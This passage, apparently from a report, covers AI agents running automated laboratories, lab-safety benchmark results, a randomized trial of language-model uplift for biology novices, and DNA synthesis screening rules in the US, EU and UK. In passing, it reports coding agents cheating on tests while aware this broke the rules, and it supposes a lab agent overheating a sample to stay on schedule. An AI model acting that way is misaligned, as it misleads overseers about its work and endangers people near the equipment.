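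The US government has begun paying for this kind of equipment on a large scale. In December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright opened a $47-million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The system is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science. The programme has awarded hundreds of millions of dollars, some of it intended to connect AI models, automated equipment and data across the national laboratories. The National Science Foundation is also trying to set common standards for equipment, software and data.

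Competition with China is part of the motive. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, has called for more federal investment and tighter export controls on biotechnology equipment.

Ginkgo now also runs a cloud laboratory that is open to the public. Scientists describe an experiment, receive a price and have robots in Boston run it. The service gets only a handful of new inquiries a day. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, compares today's laboratory automation to Waymo's driverless cars five years ago. In drug development, where companies have invested heavily, Scientific American reports that the payoff remains unproven for most of them.

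### What slows adoption

Laboratory robots are expensive, and the less they are used, the more each experiment costs. Scientific American describes a $1-million robotic setup for studying microbes from cattle. Spread over five years, that price comes to about $550 a day before materials and wages, which is $5.50 per experiment at 100 experiments a day, or $55 at ten. Sharing a cloud laboratory makes more sense for a scientist who needs robots only occasionally, provided it has the right instruments.

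Robots also can't speed up a slow reaction. Fei and colleagues' samples spent an average of 21 hours in each heating cycle, and most cell-free reactions took about 20 hours. Automation helps mainly by running many experiments at once. Two furnaces that each hold six samples could heat about 700 in 53 days of continuous use, about twice as many as Fei and colleagues made. GPT-5 had only five chances in six months to learn from a completed round. An agent in a laboratory therefore has to plan large batches well.

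Many laboratory instruments are hard to control with outside software. Early on, the A-Lab team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that a robot could press its start button. Other instruments accept only rigid scripts written for that model of instrument. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a newer laboratory in which agents connect to the instruments through MCP, a standard that also connects agents to office software. In three rounds, the laboratory produced an enzyme for reading DNA that made 37% fewer errors than a commercial one.

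Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has tested a similar idea with AutoLabs, an agent that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot. The instructions for four of five test experiments always loaded correctly, and those for the fifth usually did. But the robot could fully carry out only two of the five, according to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The researchers tested only one robot in one laboratory.

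Noisy measurements waste experiments. In the cell-free project's early plates, results for the same mixture often varied by more than 40%. With four copies of each, one mixture would have to outperform another by about 57% before the difference clearly exceeded the noise. GPT-5 noted the problem in its notebook, and staff changed some stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately. Typical variation fell to 17%, which made differences of about 24% detectable.

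Preparing materials can also be difficult. In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used the A-Lab to test 1,035 pairs of starting materials. Several powders needed grinding with a mortar and pestle before the robots could dispense them. The team dropped six others because they absorbed too much water or raised safety concerns. The robots couldn't handle some samples that turned into liquid or a clay-like material when heated.

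### How much work people still do

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot instructions, built the link between GPT-5 and the laboratory, and improved the materials between rounds. Smith and colleagues' statement that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies therefore describes the daily running of the experiment better than the whole project. The paper lists eight people who made cell extract and six who monitored the laboratory remotely, but not their hours, so readers can't tell how much labour the system saved.

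In the newer A-Lab, people still seal the samples before X-ray measurement and help with the electrical tests. Fei and colleagues say that full automation is technically possible, but that they chose a partly manual process for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility. At the original A-Lab, robots work through the night, but a jammed rack or spilled sample can stop everything. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and try to fix the problem.

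A small staff can be enough for a narrow task. One automation engineer and one microbiologist run the $1-million cattle project. But the staff need the right expertise. In the AutoLabs tests, an expert's help made the robot instructions more accurate, while non-experts who answered the agent's questions made them less accurate than when the agent worked alone. Even the expert missed some errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment.

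People also still check the A-Lab's conclusions. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) reports that human experts make the final identification and redo the analysis when they disagree with the software. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) describes how a diffraction specialist similarly checked 240 syntheses.

For the 1,035 reactions, two experts independently evaluated each of 1,351 X-ray scans, and a third settled disagreements. If we assume each evaluation took five minutes, the first two experts would have needed about 225 hours in total, while the instrument needed only about 180 hours to make the scans.

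## Accidents and misuse in AI-assisted laboratories

AI brings two separate dangers into laboratories. An honest scientist's agent may cause an accident, or a malicious person may use AI to do something they couldn't have done alone. Fires and leaks have to be prevented before the robot starts, whereas an expert can correct a false discovery weeks later by rereading an X-ray scan. A lock that stops a robot from overheating a flask helps prevent accidents but does little to prevent misuse. The remedy for misuse is to refuse dangerous people the advice, materials or equipment.

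### A written exam in laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of realistic laboratory scenes in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts chose the points to test from textbooks and official safety guidance, GPT-4o drafted many of the questions, and experts checked them. For each scene, the models had to list the hazards and predict the consequences of particular unsafe actions.

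| Test | Number of questions | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | 87% | GPT-4o |
| Multiple choice with a picture | 133 | 85% | GPT-4o |
| Predicting the consequences of an unsafe action | 1,512 | 86% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Naming the hazards in a scene | 1,616 | 68% | GPT-4o-mini |

The models were better at predicting the result of a mistake they had read about than at noticing what could go wrong. They often focused on the most dramatic hazard and missed others. In one scene, where students heat flammable solvents in open containers, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of fire several times but left out burns from the hot containers and harm from breathing the vapour. The models averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on improper operation, probably the category that matters most for an agent in charge of equipment.

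GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest on identifying hazards, partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues asked for exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini scored higher. The score is a proxy for useful safety advice, and a long list can raise it without helping a technician who reads only the first few lines.

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored lower than Gemini 1.5 Flash on consequences. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models laboratories can use now. GPT-4o helped draft the questions, which may have raised its scores.

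Giving a model tools did not reliably help. ChemCrow, an agent built for chemistry, did slightly worse than the plain model on the text questions and slightly better on the scenes. Letting models look up safety documents lowered most scores, perhaps because general advice distracted them from the details of the case. Extra training on similar questions worked better and brought a small model close to DeepSeek-R1 at naming hazards.

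### Why a good score is not enough

The exam gives a model the important facts in writing, but an agent that runs an instrument has to find them in sensor readings and stock lists, some of which will be wrong. For example, a temperature probe that has slipped out of its flask gives a believable false value. In the experiment with planted faults cited at the start, agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but 59% of the time when it returned a believable false value.

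An agent may know a rule and still break it. Coding agents have cheated on tests while noting in their reasoning that cheating was against the rules. A laboratory agent could likewise describe the danger of overheating a sample and then raise the temperature because the run was behind schedule.

Some errors are unrelated to safety knowledge, such as the unit conversion mistake that spoiled one of GPT-5's plates. A similar mistake could lead an agent to add ten times too much of a reactive chemical. Some agents in Anthropic's usage data appeared to be handling such chemicals.

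Physical limits on the equipment can catch some of the hazards the agent misses. Suppose one procedure in 50 contains a serious hazard, and the agent overlooks three in ten of these hazards, which is close to the best score in the exam. In 500 procedures there are ten hazards, and the agent misses three. If a temperature cut-off or a list of forbidden combinations independently stops nine in ten of the hazards the agent misses, one gets through about every 1,700 procedures. The cut-off works equally well whether the agent misread a sensor, ignored a rule or got its units wrong.

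Robots can also make laboratories safer, because a spill inside a sealed chamber may hurt no one if nobody is nearby. The danger returns if the robot jams and someone has to open the chamber. That person may not know what the agent mixed overnight, so the agent's record of the contents needs to be accurate and easy to find.

Zhou and colleagues cite official figures of 227 serious injuries and 57 deaths from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024. These figures are not limited to laboratories. The researchers do not attribute any of the accidents they describe to AI, and they present harm from AI advice as a possibility.

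Such harm might also be hard to recognise. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, over 10% regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30% had at least moderate trust in the suggestions. If one of them followed bad advice and was hurt, investigators might record only an unsafe procedure unless they asked where it came from.

### A trial with 153 novices

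The important measure for misuse is uplift, the ability a person gains from AI beyond what other sources, such as a web search, provide. By early 2025, models already did very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

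*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to language models affects novices' performance in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one, 77 people could use language models and the internet, and in the other, 76 could use only the internet. Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

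The five tasks covered basic skills such as measuring small volumes of liquid and growing cells. Together they modeled the work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were switched off, so participants may have received more help than ordinary users of the same models would.

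| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5%) | 5 of 76 (7%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 69% | 55% |
| The same task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) |

The first row, the main outcome the researchers registered in advance, showed no benefit from the models. The gap in the second row would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the models made no difference. The third row is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the researchers tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one such result could easily be luck. Leaving out people who dropped out also undoes some of the benefit of assigning the groups at random.

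### How much help the trial could have missed

So few participants succeeded that the trial could not detect moderate uplift in the main outcome. Even if ten people in the language-model group had finished, compared with five in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Under the test the researchers used, significance would have required about 13 successes in the language-model group.

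Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that the language models made success less likely. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a tenfold benefit is very unlikely for these models and novices.

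People with language models also got further before they failed. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never begins a task fails all of its steps. Still, an attacker with more than eight weeks might turn partial progress into success.

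The records show that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong materials for a task involving DNA, which may be why their help was limited. Participants with language models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

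### Written tests and developers' warnings

A computer-based study published in the same month found much larger uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible.

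The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were missing some of the available knowledge because they asked poor questions or ignored good answers. Together, the two studies suggest that language models already gave beginners a great deal of help with written problems, but much less with physical work. The studies don't show how much a model could help a trained biologist, who can ask better questions and already has the manual skills.

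The models used in the hands-on trial are now more than a year old, and AI has advanced quickly since. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's organisers, recommends repeating such trials every six months and starting to develop ways to test experts, according to GovAI. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them, not the cost.

The same organiser warns that nobody yet knows whether these trials overstate or understate the real effect. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might struggle to get. But they worked alone and could not ask an expert, whereas a determined group could recruit one.

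AI developers have publicly acknowledged the danger. In an open letter of June 2026, researchers and AI company executives called for compulsory screening of DNA orders. They judged that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", as quoted in a letter from the US senator Jon Ossoff to the White House (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the open letter.

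Screening would put most of the work on DNA suppliers, which would benefit AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for rules for AI companies themselves, including compulsory outside testing of their models, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

### Scarce skills and remote laboratories

There is a good case that the danger from novices is still small. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise when cells look unhealthy. About 94% of participants in the trial failed to complete the core tasks, even with good equipment, 156 hours of laboratory time and no need to hide their work. A person planning an attack would face many further difficulties, and improved written advice would solve only some of them.

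Remote laboratories could weaken this argument. In a cloud laboratory, robots and trained staff do the physical work, so the customer's lack of manual skill matters less. An agent could also write the request itself, so the work would not depend on a novice asking the right questions. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, warns that advances in AI, DNA synthesis and laboratory robots are giving more people access to the skills needed for high-risk research. It also names automated cloud laboratories as a security concern, but that concern is mainly about outsiders corrupting data or tampering with equipment.

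For now, remote laboratories replace only part of a scientist's skill, since robots still can't carry out many experiments without help. Remote laboratories have staff who can question a request, and they can keep a record of who made it, while someone experimenting in private faces neither check. Moving experiments into remote laboratories could reduce misuse if the laboratories review requests carefully, but increase it if they compete by asking few questions.

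### Checking customers, orders and experiments

The best-developed safeguard is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which many laboratories buy from companies that build it to a customer's specification. To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare it with sequences of concern, meaning genetic material linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the DNA.

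The customer check matters because nearly all alarms will be false. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, of which ten are dangerous (an invented figure, and probably much too high). If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless orders, the supplier has about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Refusing every flagged order would block much legitimate research, including work on vaccines. To tell the cases apart, staff need to know who the customer is and why they want the material.

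*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. By then, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa also want ordering to stay cheap and easy for honest customers, and want companies and governments to avoid publishing details that would help an attacker find a careless supplier. Withholding those details limits what the public can learn about how well screening works.

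Remote laboratories could apply the same two checks to whole experiments. Reviewers would need to know who is requesting the experiment, what materials it involves and whether it makes sense for its stated purpose. Ginkgo's public cloud laboratory gets so few new inquiries that a specialist could read every one. That would be much harder if customers' agents sent thousands of requests.

Human approval also has to suit the scale of the work. Approving each of the tens of thousands of mixtures in GPT-5's project would be as impractical as approving every order a trading agent places. A safety officer could instead approve a list of ingredients, maximum amounts and machine settings, and let the agent vary the mixture within those limits. A person would have to approve any new ingredient. These limits protect against accidents only to the extent that the officer foresaw what the approved ingredients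 could do together. To protect against misuse, the officer must work for the laboratory, because a malicious customer would approve their own experiment.

### The law in the United States, Europe and Britain

The three governments have chosen different approaches to getting suppliers to screen. These approaches closely match the options compared in RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*: a general legal duty, a condition on public research funding, and voluntary guidance.

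| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Proposed Biotech Act | Guidance of October 2024 |
| Approach | Condition of federal research funding | General legal duty | Voluntary |
| Stage | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 | Proposal, as of April 2026 | In use, with ministers considering a law in August 2026 |

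The American policy will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. They must not run any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

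ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an earlier version of this funding condition, which the US government released in April 2024. That version relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, NIST, the standards agency, will set the standards and verify the screening services. NTI adds that NIST will send test orders to check whether screening works, which should be more informative than a supplier's assurance. However, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a future president could change the policy.

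The larger gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for it. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close this gap. The House bill was introduced on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover every supplier early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

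The European Union's proposed Biotech Act describes national rules on screening as "divergent or absent", according to a Council of the European Union document. The act would impose common duties to screen and report for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It would also create an advisory group to watch for new dangers, including those from AI models used in biology. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the act as a legislative proposal in April. EU ministers have since agreed a negotiating position on a companion directive, but this does not bring the screening duties into force, because that directive deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*.

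The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers all users and providers of synthetic DNA in the UK, but following it is voluntary, according to a government policy paper. In July 2026, the government said it would decide within a year whether to require screening by law. Ministers were considering new legislation by August, according to The Star. One option would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities.

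These measures mainly cover the supply of DNA and the machines that make it. They were not written as general rules for what a remote laboratory may do for its customers, although existing safety and weapons laws still apply to its work. A laboratory that reviews requests carefully may therefore be doing more than DNA-screening rules require, at a cost that a less careful competitor avoids.

National rules are also limited because customers can order DNA from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling in the American market. A foreign supplier with many federally funded customers has a strong reason to comply, but one that sells only to private buyers would have little reason to until Congress extends the requirement to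 those buyers.
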